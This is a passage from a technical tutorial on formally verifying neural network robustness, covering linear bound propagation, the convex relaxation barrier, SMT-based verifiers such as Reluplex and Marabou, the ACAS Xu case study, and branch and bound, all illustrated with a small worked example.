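ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2.

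Since x1 is at most 1, the sum is at most 3 and m is at least −0.5. Singh and colleagues introduce DeepPoly with the same two neurons on the same square and also get an upper bound of 3, although the sum's true maximum is 2.

The certificate fails by the same margin as DeepZ's. Both ReLUs have a negative weight in m, so the lower bound on m uses only their upper lines, which are the same as in DeepZ. DeepPoly's freer choice of lower line affects only the upper bound on m. It uses slope 0 for both neurons and gets m ≤ 2.5, which is exact, while DeepZ got 3.5.

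The area rule gives a tie here because u = −l. CROWN breaks the tie the other way and uses slope 1, which gives m ≤ 2.5 − 2·x1 and hence only m ≤ 4.5. So two slopes that leave the same area at the neuron can give quite different bounds at the output.

### Tuning the slopes: α-CROWN

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the area rule with a search. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so its method, α-CROWN, treats the slopes of all unstable neurons as adjustable parameters. It computes the bound on m and its gradient with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes slightly in the direction that improves the bound, resets any that have left the interval from 0 to 1, and repeats. It can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no gradient steps.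 Each step requires another full backward pass through the network.

On region A, lower slopes a and b for the two neurons give m ≤ 2.5 + 2·max(a, b), so the search pushes both towards 0 and recovers the exact upper bound. The search can't improve the lower bound, which doesn't depend on a or b.

Xu and colleagues point out that, in deeper networks, if l and u stay fixed for every neuron, the best slopes give the same bound on m as a linear program that uses the full triangles. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard solvers find the exact minimum. α-CROWN can do better than this program because changing the slopes in early layers tightens l and u in later ones, whereas the program keeps l and u fixed.

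### The convex relaxation barrier

Solving the linear program on region A doesn't improve the bound either. The program constrains each neuron's output y by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ 0.5·z + 1. At the input (1, 0), both ReLU inputs and both true outputs are 1, but these constraints allow each output to be 1.5, so the program's maximum is again 3.

Any convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph over [−2, 2] contains the end points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so it also contains the segment between them, which passes through (1, 1.5). Any method that encloses each ReLU separately, in a convex shape over that neuron's own input, therefore has to allow 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 on region A. Changing the solver or replacing the triangle with another such shape would not rule out 3.

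Salman and colleagues proved a general version of this limit and called it the convex relaxation barrier. Their framework covers methods that replace each activation function by a convex enclosure over an interval of inputs, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. It also covers several "dual" methods, which add a weighted penalty for violating each constraint and choose the weights that give the best lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from these dual methods is the same whether they are applied to the exact network or a relaxed one. For ReLU networks, none of the methods in the framework can give a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles, provided that its l and u are also as tight as linear programming can make them.

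Salman and colleagues computed that best possible bound, which they called LP-ALL, to find out how much this limit matters in practice. LP-ALL requires two linear programs for every hidden neuron, to get its l and u, and then one for every rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. For comparison, they also ran a fast dual method, an attack that searches for adversarial examples by following gradients, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit.

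The results below bound the robust error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images for which the network mislabels some point within the stated max-norm radius of the image. The attack gives a lower bound, and the other three methods give upper bounds.

| Training | Radius | Attack (at least) | Exact solver (at most) | LP-ALL (at most) | Fast dual method (at most) |
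|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the extra computation raised the share of certified images from about 29% to 38%, while the attack found adversarial examples for only 16%. The exact solver often ran out of time, so some of the remaining gap could come from adversarial examples that the attack missed. Missed examples can explain less of the gap in the first row, where the true robust error is at most 5.8%, so at least four percentage points of LP-ALL's 10.0% come from the relaxation.

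Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the distance to the nearest adversarial example the attack found. On MNIST, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained for verification. They used only ten images per dataset, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the last row of the table shows the same pattern. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier matters much less for a network whose training has already made the relaxation tight.

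### Relaxing a neuron over its layer's inputs

The proof that 3 is unavoidable assumed each enclosure depends only on the neuron's own input z. If an enclosure can instead depend on all the values that feed into z, enclosing neurons one at a time is enough to certify region A.

Consider ReLU(x1 + x2) on the square. Since x1 is at most 1, x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2. The quantity 1 + x2 is also never negative, so

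ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2.

For the same reasons, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives an upper bound of 2, so m is at least 0.5, and this lower bound is exact.

The triangle misses this because its upper line, 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1, is the average of two limits, 1 + x2 and, by symmetry, 1 + x1, whereas the true output is at most the smaller of the two. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this kind of relaxation. Its fast propagation algorithm uses no constraint that links two neurons, yet it gave better verification results than the best possible method within the barrier.

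### Constraints on several neurons

Another way past the barrier is to enclose several neurons at once. Let z1 and z2 be the two ReLU inputs on region A, and y1 and y2 the outputs. Each input ranges over [−2, 2], but their sum z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at most 2. This constraint cuts the corner (2, 2), where both outputs would be 2, off the square of input pairs and leaves a five-sided region. The sum of two ReLUs is convex, so its largest value on this region is at a corner. It equals 2 at (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and 0 at (−2, −2). So y1 + y2 ≤ 2, and the certificate succeeds with the exact margin of 0.5.

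kPoly and PRIMA are verifiers that compute joint constraints of this kind for many small groups of neurons. The difficulty is that the number of possible groups, and the number of corners and faces per group, grow very quickly. In their survey, Li and colleagues rank multi-neuron relaxations as the tightest of the deterministic incomplete methods, ahead of semidefinite relaxations, linear programming, linear bounds, zonotopes and boxes, in that order. They put the cost anywhere from that of ordinary linear bounds to exponential in the number of neurons, depending on how many constraints the user allows.

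A single inequality such as y1 + y2 ≤ 2 is also called a cutting plane. Every pair of outputs the neurons can actually produce satisfies it, but the false solution in which both outputs are 1.5 does not. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS get their cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver, which represents each neuron's on-or-off state as a whole-number variable, and then use them in bound propagation. Both build on β-CROWN, which adds case-splitting to α-CROWN. Splitting an unstable neuron into its two cases is another way past the barrier. The verifier α,β-CROWN, described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), also relies on splitting.

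### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations use quadratic facts instead of linear ones. A ReLU's output y is either 0 or equal to its input z, so y² = y·z. On region A, let s = y1 + y2 and d = y1 − y2. Adding the equation for the two neurons and rearranging gives

s² + d² = 2·x1·s + 2·x2·d.

Since x2² is at most 1, the term 2·x2·d is at most 1 + d². Cancelling d² leaves s² ≤ 2·x1·s + 1, and the right side is at most 2s + 1. So s is at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, and m is at least about 0.09. This bound is looser than the joint constraint's, but it still certifies A. A semidefinite program searches for the best combination of such quadratic facts, as LipSDP does for the Lipschitz constant.

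The search takes a lot of computation because it involves products between all pairs of neurons. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that the time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and they consider these methods impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. SDP-CROWN adds a small part of the semidefinite approach to α-CROWN for Euclidean-ball regions.

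Linear bound propagation handles Euclidean balls badly because it builds its lines on a box around the ball, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. On the disc of radius 1.2 around the origin in the running network, each ReLU input ranges over ±1.2·√2 ≈ ±1.70, so its upper line is 0.5·z + 0.85. The two lines add up to x1 + 1.70, which can reach 2.90, so the certificate fails. But the pair of inputs (z1, z2) also stays within a disc, of radius 1.70, so the two inputs can't both be at the ends of their ranges. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and reduces the constant from 1.70 to 1.2, the smallest value that is valid on this disc. The bound becomes x1 + 1.2 ≤ 2.4, which is exact and gives m ≥ 0.1. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 2 also gives m ≥ 0.1.

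The correction needs one extra parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs about n² for a layer of n neurons. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for one layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, the correction can shrink the constant by a factor of up to √n. For deeper networks they rely on experiments. They measured certified accuracy on the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Times are averages per image on one GPU, except for the product Lipschitz bound, where the time is the total for computing the Lipschitz constant. Three of their nine networks are shown here.

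| Network and Euclidean radius | Limit set by attack | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Product Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% (0.02 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 81.5% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |

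The CIFAR-10 network in the last row has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a full semidefinite program. Chiu and colleagues could run one on the fully connected MNIST network, where it certified 53% of the images, nearly all those the attack failed to break. It took about 18 minutes per image. The linear program with triangles certified only 9%. This network was also the only one of the nine on which the cutting-plane methods beat SDP-CROWN, and they took about 70 times as long.

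The product Lipschitz bound did better than α-CROWN on all nine networks, although Li and colleagues rank general Lipschitz bounds below every kind of linear relaxation. Much of its advantage comes from the training, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz bound so that there would be some Euclidean robustness to certify. This favours any method that depends on such a bound. The experiments also cover only Euclidean balls. A max-norm ball is already a box, so SDP-CROWN's correction would have no gap between the ball and its box to remove at the input.

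## Verification as a search for a counterexample: SMT and Reluplex

When boxes, zonotopes or linear bounds fail to certify a property, the property may still be true. SMT-based verification determines whether it is by searching for an input that violates it. If the solver finds one, that input is a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the proof certifies the property.

### Writing the property as a formula

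Albarghouthi writes a property as an implication: if the input lies in the region and the network computes the output, then the output is acceptable. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is a set of values for which the input lies in the region, the network's equations hold, and the output is unacceptable.

Take region A of the running network, m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Write z1 and z2 for the values going into the two ReLUs and y1 and y2 for the values coming out. The formula combines these conditions:

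- Region: −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.
- Network: z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y1 = ReLU(z1) and y2 = ReLU(z2).
- Negated property: y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5, which is the same as m ≤ 0.

Any solution contains an input in the box where m is not positive. If the formula has no solution, m is positive on the whole box, so the network assigns the same label to every input in it.

Every condition except the ReLUs is linear. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two linear cases, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. This encoding is exact, so a procedure that always decides such formulas correctly is a sound and complete verifier. Sigmoid has no exact encoding in linear arithmetic, so Albarghouthi covers its curve with a staircase of boxes. One box, for instance, allows any output from 0.5 to 0.73 for inputs between 0 and 1. Proofs remain valid under this encoding, but a solution may not be a real counterexample.

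When there are several rival classes, the user runs one query for each. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) began with the rival that had the second-highest score at the centre of the region, because solvers usually find a counterexample faster than they prove there is none.

The region can be any set that linear inequalities can describe, including max-norm and ℓ1 balls but not Euclidean balls, which have curved boundaries. When Gopinath and colleagues wanted to check a Euclidean ball, they instead checked the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, which lies inside it. Any counterexample found there is also in the Euclidean ball, but a proof for the ℓ1 ball covers only part of the Euclidean ball.

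### SAT solvers, theories and simplex

A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a Boolean formula true. The classic algorithm, DPLL, alternates between deduction and guessing. Whenever only one unassigned variable can still make a clause true, DPLL sets that variable to make the clause true. When no such clause remains, it guesses the value of a variable and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. After each contradiction, modern solvers also add a clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it.

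A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether a formula can be satisfied when its basic statements belong to a theory such as linear arithmetic. In the usual design, DPLL(T), a SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable. It picks a set of inequalities that would make the formula true and passes them to a theory solver, which checks whether they can hold together. If they can't, the SAT solver adds a clause that rules out that set and tries again. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, the formula requires x ≥ 10 and also either x < 0 or y ≥ 0. The SAT solver might first pick x ≥ 10 and x < 0, which the theory solver rejects. The SAT solver then picks x ≥ 10 and y ≥ 0, and these hold when x = 10 and y = 0.

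For linear arithmetic, the theory solver is usually the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947. Some variables can be set directly, and the equations determine the rest. Simplex starts with every variable at 0, so the equations hold but some variables may be outside their bounds. It picks an out-of-bounds variable and moves it to its bound by changing a variable it depends on. The two then swap roles, which is called a pivot, and the search continues. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables it depends on can move any further in the direction that would help, no solution exists. A fixed rule for choosing variables guarantees that the procedure stops.

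On region A, an SMT solver can go through the four combinations of active and inactive neurons.

| Active neurons | y1 + y2 equals | Largest value on region A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2·x1 | 2 |
| First only | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Second only | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

None of these reaches 2.5, so the formula has no solution. This certifies region A, which boxes, DeepZ and the ordinary linear bounds all failed to certify.

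A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report that solvers run into this growth in practice as well as in theory. They also prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

### Early verifiers

According to Albarghouthi, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) were the first to encode a neural network as constraints for verification, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced each activation function with a coarser description in linear constraints and passed the result to the SMT solver HySAT. If the solver found no counterexample, the original network was also safe. If it found one that did not hold for the original network, they refined the description and ran the solver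 again. Their networks had 6 nodes, and Katz and colleagues put the approach's limit at about 20 hidden nodes. Another group extended a solver specifically for a network that balanced a pendulum, and still found 26 nodes difficult.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes DLV, a tool that uses the SMT solver Z3 and handles much larger networks by searching a finite set of points. The user specifies a family of small changes, called manipulations, and DLV explores the region by applying them one after another. It can also work layer by layer, searching a region around the values in a hidden layer instead of around the pixels. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the method could handle VGG16, a large image classifier, despite its high complexity.

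DLV's guarantee depends on the manipulations being minimal, meaning that no smaller step within one of them would reveal a different label. Huang and colleagues defend discrete steps by pointing out that digital images have discrete pixel values, but they concede that searching a whole region in unit steps is impractical. Katz and colleagues object that the network could still misbehave between the points DLV checks, a possibility an exact encoding rules out.

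Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, kept the encoding exact but let the SAT solver reject many cases at once. In Ehlers's tool, Planet, the SAT solver chooses the neurons' states one by one. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program to check whether the states chosen so far are compatible with the region and the negated property, using the triangle relaxation for every neuron whose state is still open. If the linear program has no solution, Planet discards every way of completing that partial choice. It then looks for a small group of the chosen states that already conflict, since a clause with fewer states rules out more of the search.

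Planet also includes the negated property when it computes bounds on the neurons. A forward pass can't do this, because it starts from the input region and knows nothing about the output condition. On region A this makes case-splitting unnecessary:

1. Both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2], so the triangles give y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 2. A counterexample needs y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5 and therefore x1 ≥ 0.5.
2. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must then be at least −0.5.
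3. Over the smaller range [−0.5, 2], the triangle's upper line is 0.8·z + 0.4. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4.

That is below 2.5, so there is no counterexample. The same triangles allowed a sum of 3 when their ranges came from the input region alone.

Ehlers compared Planet with the SMT solver Yices and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, on 500 problems about vehicle collisions. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical until Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to their input. With those constraints, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was slightly faster in most cases. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from this linear relaxation rather than from Planet's own search.

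Planet also handled an MNIST network with 1,341 nodes, including max pooling. For an image of a 3, it proved in under two minutes that changing each pixel by up to 8%, with pixels near the border fixed, could not make the network label it a 4. At 12%, Planet timed out after four hours. Ehlers then tried smoother noise, which could be large as long as the changes to neighbouring pixels differed by at most 5%. Planet proved in about nine minutes that this noise could not turn the 3 into a 4 either. Such constraints are easy to add to a formula, but the region they define is neither a box nor a norm ball.

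### How Reluplex postpones case-splitting

Katz and colleagues changed the theory solver itself. Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", treats violated ReLU constraints the same way. It represents each ReLU by a variable z, which connects to the previous layer, and a variable y, which connects to the next. During the search, y may temporarily differ from ReLU(z).

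The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run simplex on the linear equations and bounds, ignoring the ReLUs. If they have no solution, neither does the full formula.
2. If every pair now satisfies y = ReLU(z), stop, because this is a solution.
3. Otherwise, pick a broken pair and repair it by setting y to ReLU(z) or z to y. If the equations currently determine the variable that has to change, pivot first so that it can be set directly.
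4. Return to step 1, since the repair may have pushed other variables out of bounds.
5. If the same pair keeps breaking, split the problem into two, one with z ≥ 0 and y = z and the other with z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Solve both.

Katz and colleagues split on a pair after five repairs or pivots, a number they chose by experiment. Without the split in step 5, the algorithm could loop forever, because repairing a ReLU can violate a bound and correcting that bound can violate a ReLU again. Splitting guarantees that the search ends, since each ReLU needs at most one split along any branch and simplex can decide what remains.

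Ideally, the solver never has to split most of the ReLUs. It needs only one set of values that satisfies all the constraints to find a counterexample, and it may prove that none exists by reaching a contradiction while many neurons could still be either active or inactive.

The query y1 + y2 ≥ 1.5 on region A shows how repairs can find a solution. A solution is an input where the margin is 1 or less. One possible run goes like this:

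| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | y1 | z2 | y2 | Next problem to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y1 + y2 is below 1.5 |
| Raise y1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | y1 differs from ReLU(z1) |
| Raise z1 to 1.5 through x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 to 1 and raise x2 to keep z1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | y2 differs from ReLU(z2) |
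| Lower z2 to 0 and keep z1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | None |

The final row satisfies every condition, so the margin at (0.75, 0.75) is exactly 1. The solver repaired each ReLU once and never had to split. Other repairs could have led to another solution, such as (0.75, 0), or taken many more steps.

### Tightening bounds and undoing splits

The query y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5 has no solution, so repairs alone would go on forever. Splitting would settle it in at most the four cases listed earlier. Reluplex can often avoid such splits by tightening bounds as it searches. When an equation expresses one variable as a weighted sum of others, the bounds on the others give bounds on that variable. Box propagation uses the same arithmetic, but only from the input towards the output, while Reluplex can apply it to any equation that simplex produces.

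Here y1 equals the sum of the outputs minus y2. The sum must be at least 2.5, and y2 is at most 2 because its input is at most 2. So y1 must be at least 0.5, and the first neuron must be active. By the same reasoning, the second must be active. With both active, the sum equals 2·x1 and can't exceed 2, which contradicts the query and completes the proof without any splits.

Tightening bounds takes time, and ordinary simplex programs do it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile because each ReLU it fixes could otherwise double the remaining work. In their experiments, after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others.

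Reluplex also uses conflict analysis, a technique from SAT solvers. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and then finds that some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the first five splits already imply the contradiction, Reluplex can undo splits six through eight together instead of trying the other half of each.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares Reluplex with Planet, both of which use conflict analysis. Planet has the tighter relaxation, so it can reject partial cases that Reluplex would have to explore further. But Reluplex, unlike Planet, also searches heuristically for a solution, so it can stop as soon as a repair happens to produce one.

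### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version of the system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. An array of 45 small networks could replace the table and would take up less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests are not a proof.

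Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

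Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them. Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three in about a second each. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

This comparison tested how fast the solvers find counterexamples, not how fast they prove there are none, because all eight queries had solutions. The SMT solvers used exact arithmetic, while Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but risks rounding errors. Katz and colleagues encoded each ReLU for Gurobi with a single very large constant, which gives a loose relaxation. Ehlers's results suggest that Gurobi would have done better with good bounds on the neurons.

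The main experiment covered ten properties. Some applied to a single network and others to nearly all 45.

| Property | Result by number of networks | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, false on 35 | 23 hours | 372,903 |
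| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Proved on 42 | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | Proved on 42 | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Proved on 1 | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – | – |
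| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | False on 1 | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away, tested on another network: "clear" | Proved on 1 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. For every property, the splits were nested at most 69 deep on average, although each network has 300 ReLUs. The difficulty varied greatly even among networks of the same size. Property 4 took about five minutes per network, while the successful proofs of property 1 averaged more than two and a half hours.

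The counterexamples to property 2 reflected a mistake in the property, and Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may give "clear" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also suggested this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

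Most of these properties cover wide operating ranges. Property 6 includes intruders between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away, at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. Their bearing can be anywhere from about 40 degrees off the nose to directly behind, on either side, but their heading varies by only 0.005 radians. This region consists of two long, thin boxes with a gap between them, which the solver can represent with a few more inequalities. No norm ball has that shape, and a ball large enough to cover both boxes would also include intruders in the gap, straight ahead, where "clear" may be the wrong advice.

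Reluplex can also check local robustness. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one network at five max-norm radii from 0.01 to 0.1. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, under four minutes at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1. For another, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example within 0.05 and about ten minutes to prove that there was none within 0.025. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by putting two copies of the network in one formula, but this worked only on small networks.

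DeepSafe addressed the problem of deciding where a network should be robust. Gopinath and colleagues grouped labelled inputs into tight clusters that each contained a single label, then used Reluplex to check whether the network gave that label throughout each cluster. They tested the 40 densest clusters for one ACAS Xu network, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster. Reluplex proved 18 safe against every wrong label and found counterexamples in 6. For most of the others, it timed out on some or all labels. Experts on the system confirmed that several counterexamples were valid but considered them borderline cases of little importance. On an MNIST network, Reluplex found adversarial examples in all ten clusters tested.

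### From Reluplex to Marabou

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, started as a complete rewrite of the same algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that no longer uses Reluplex by default. This version still searches for values that satisfy the linear constraints and the ReLUs together, but a method called DeepSoI now guides the repairs.

Reluplex fixes one violated ReLU constraint at a time, which can violate others. DeepSoI tries to reduce the total violation across all ReLUs to zero. Under the triangle relaxation, a ReLU's output y is never below 0 or below its input z. The constraint therefore holds exactly when y = 0 or y = z, and the smaller of y and y − z measures the violation. DeepSoI chooses one of these two terms for each neuron and minimises the sum of the chosen terms with a linear program. If the result is above zero, it changes some of the choices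 at random.

For the query y1 + y2 ≥ 1.5 on region A, suppose DeepSoI chooses y − z for both neurons. The sum to minimize is then y1 + y2 − 2·x1, which can fall to zero once x1 reaches 0.75. The linear program could return (0.75, 0), which satisfies both ReLU constraints, ending the search in one step. When the sum stays above zero, Marabou splits on the neuron that appears to affect it most. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure in experiments.

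Marabou accepts more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraint, and users have applied it to much more than single classifiers. To find out whether a robot could get stuck in a loop, one group chained copies of the robot's control network, one for each time step, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and some of them later appeared on the real robot. Another group checked whether users of a computing cluster could get their jobs scheduled earlier by misreporting what resources they needed. Marabou proved that this was impossible for most of the job profiles examined, but it found exceptions.

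Marabou 2.0 also runs a DeepPoly analysis every time the search reaches a new state. Each split narrows the range of some neuron, and DeepPoly uses the narrower range to tighten bounds in later layers, which may fix more neurons before the solver has to split again. Among other changes that make each split faster, Marabou now records a split as a change to a variable's bounds, so simplex no longer has to rebuild its equations. This change alone cut simplex's running time by more than half.

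Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 problems, using one CPU core and a one-hour time limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 problems and at least ten times as fast on 263, and median memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The new version came second overall in the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, and first among tools that ran only on CPUs. At the time, its developers were still adding full clause learning, a technique central to the newer verifier NeuralSAT.

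## Combining case-splitting with fast bounds

Marabou runs DeepPoly after every split, and most complete verifiers now share this design. They divide a problem into cases, as an SMT solver does, and use a fast bound to settle most cases without splitting them further. Optimisation researchers have used this kind of search, called branch and bound, since 1960.

### Branch and bound

To prove that a margin m is positive throughout a region, the algorithm keeps a list of open cases. At first the list contains only the whole region. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

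1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on m over it.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case, because it can't contain a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, evaluate m at some inputs in the case. If m is zero or negative at any of them, stop, because the property is false.
4. If no counterexample turns up, split the case in two and add both halves to the list. A split either fixes an unstable neuron as active or inactive, or cuts the range of one input in two.

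When the list is empty, the property holds.

On region A of the running network, m = 2.5 − y1 − y2, where y1 and y2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The label holds if y1 + y2 stays below 2.5.

| Case | Upper bound on y1 + y2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 3 | Split the first neuron |
| First inactive | 2 | Closed |
| First active | 3 | Split the second neuron |
| First active, second inactive | 2 | Closed |
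| Both active | 2 | Closed |

When the first neuron is inactive, y1 is 0 and y2 is at most 2, so this case closes. When it is active, y1 equals x1 + x2, and the second neuron's upper line is still 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1. The resulting bound on y1 + y2 is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1) and is too high to close the case. Splitting the second neuron leaves nothing to relax, and both halves close. The proof therefore uses two splits and three cases, compared with four cases if every combination of active and inactive neurons is listed. The saving grows quickly with network size. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, closing a case after ten splits eliminates 2^290 combinations.

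Splitting the inputs also works on region A. Where x1 is at most 0, the bound on the sum falls to 1.33. The other half has a bound of 2.67, so it needs another split. Splitting it at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which are low enough to verify both pieces. Starting with x2 would have been worse, because splitting at x2 = 0 leaves a bound of 2.67 on both sides.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that it is inefficient for images, since narrowing the range of one pixel among hundreds barely changes the bounds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) splits ReLUs instead, and its method could handle convolutional networks on which earlier methods often failed.

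### Earlier verifiers as special cases

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* showed that Reluplex and Planet were already doing branch and bound. Both split on ReLUs and close a case when a linear relaxation of it has no solution. Reluplex's relaxation replaces the sloping top of the triangle with the flat limit y ≤ u, where u is the upper bound on the neuron's input. On region A, this would allow the sum to reach 4. Reluplex's repairs serve as step 3, the search for a counterexample.

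This view made it easy to swap parts between methods. The paper's best new combination, BaBSB, split the inputs, using a fast bound to compare possible splits before choosing one. It recomputed the bounds on every neuron after each split, whereas Planet built its relaxation only once. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB settled 98% within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79% in two hours. BaBSB took about 1.8 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases. Much of the gain came from recomputing the bounds. A version that kept Planet's relaxation and its ReLU splitting, but recomputed the bounds after each split, also did much better than Planet.

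Mixed-integer programming fits the same scheme. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used this approach, giving each unstable ReLU a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output y, the constraints are

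y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ and y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

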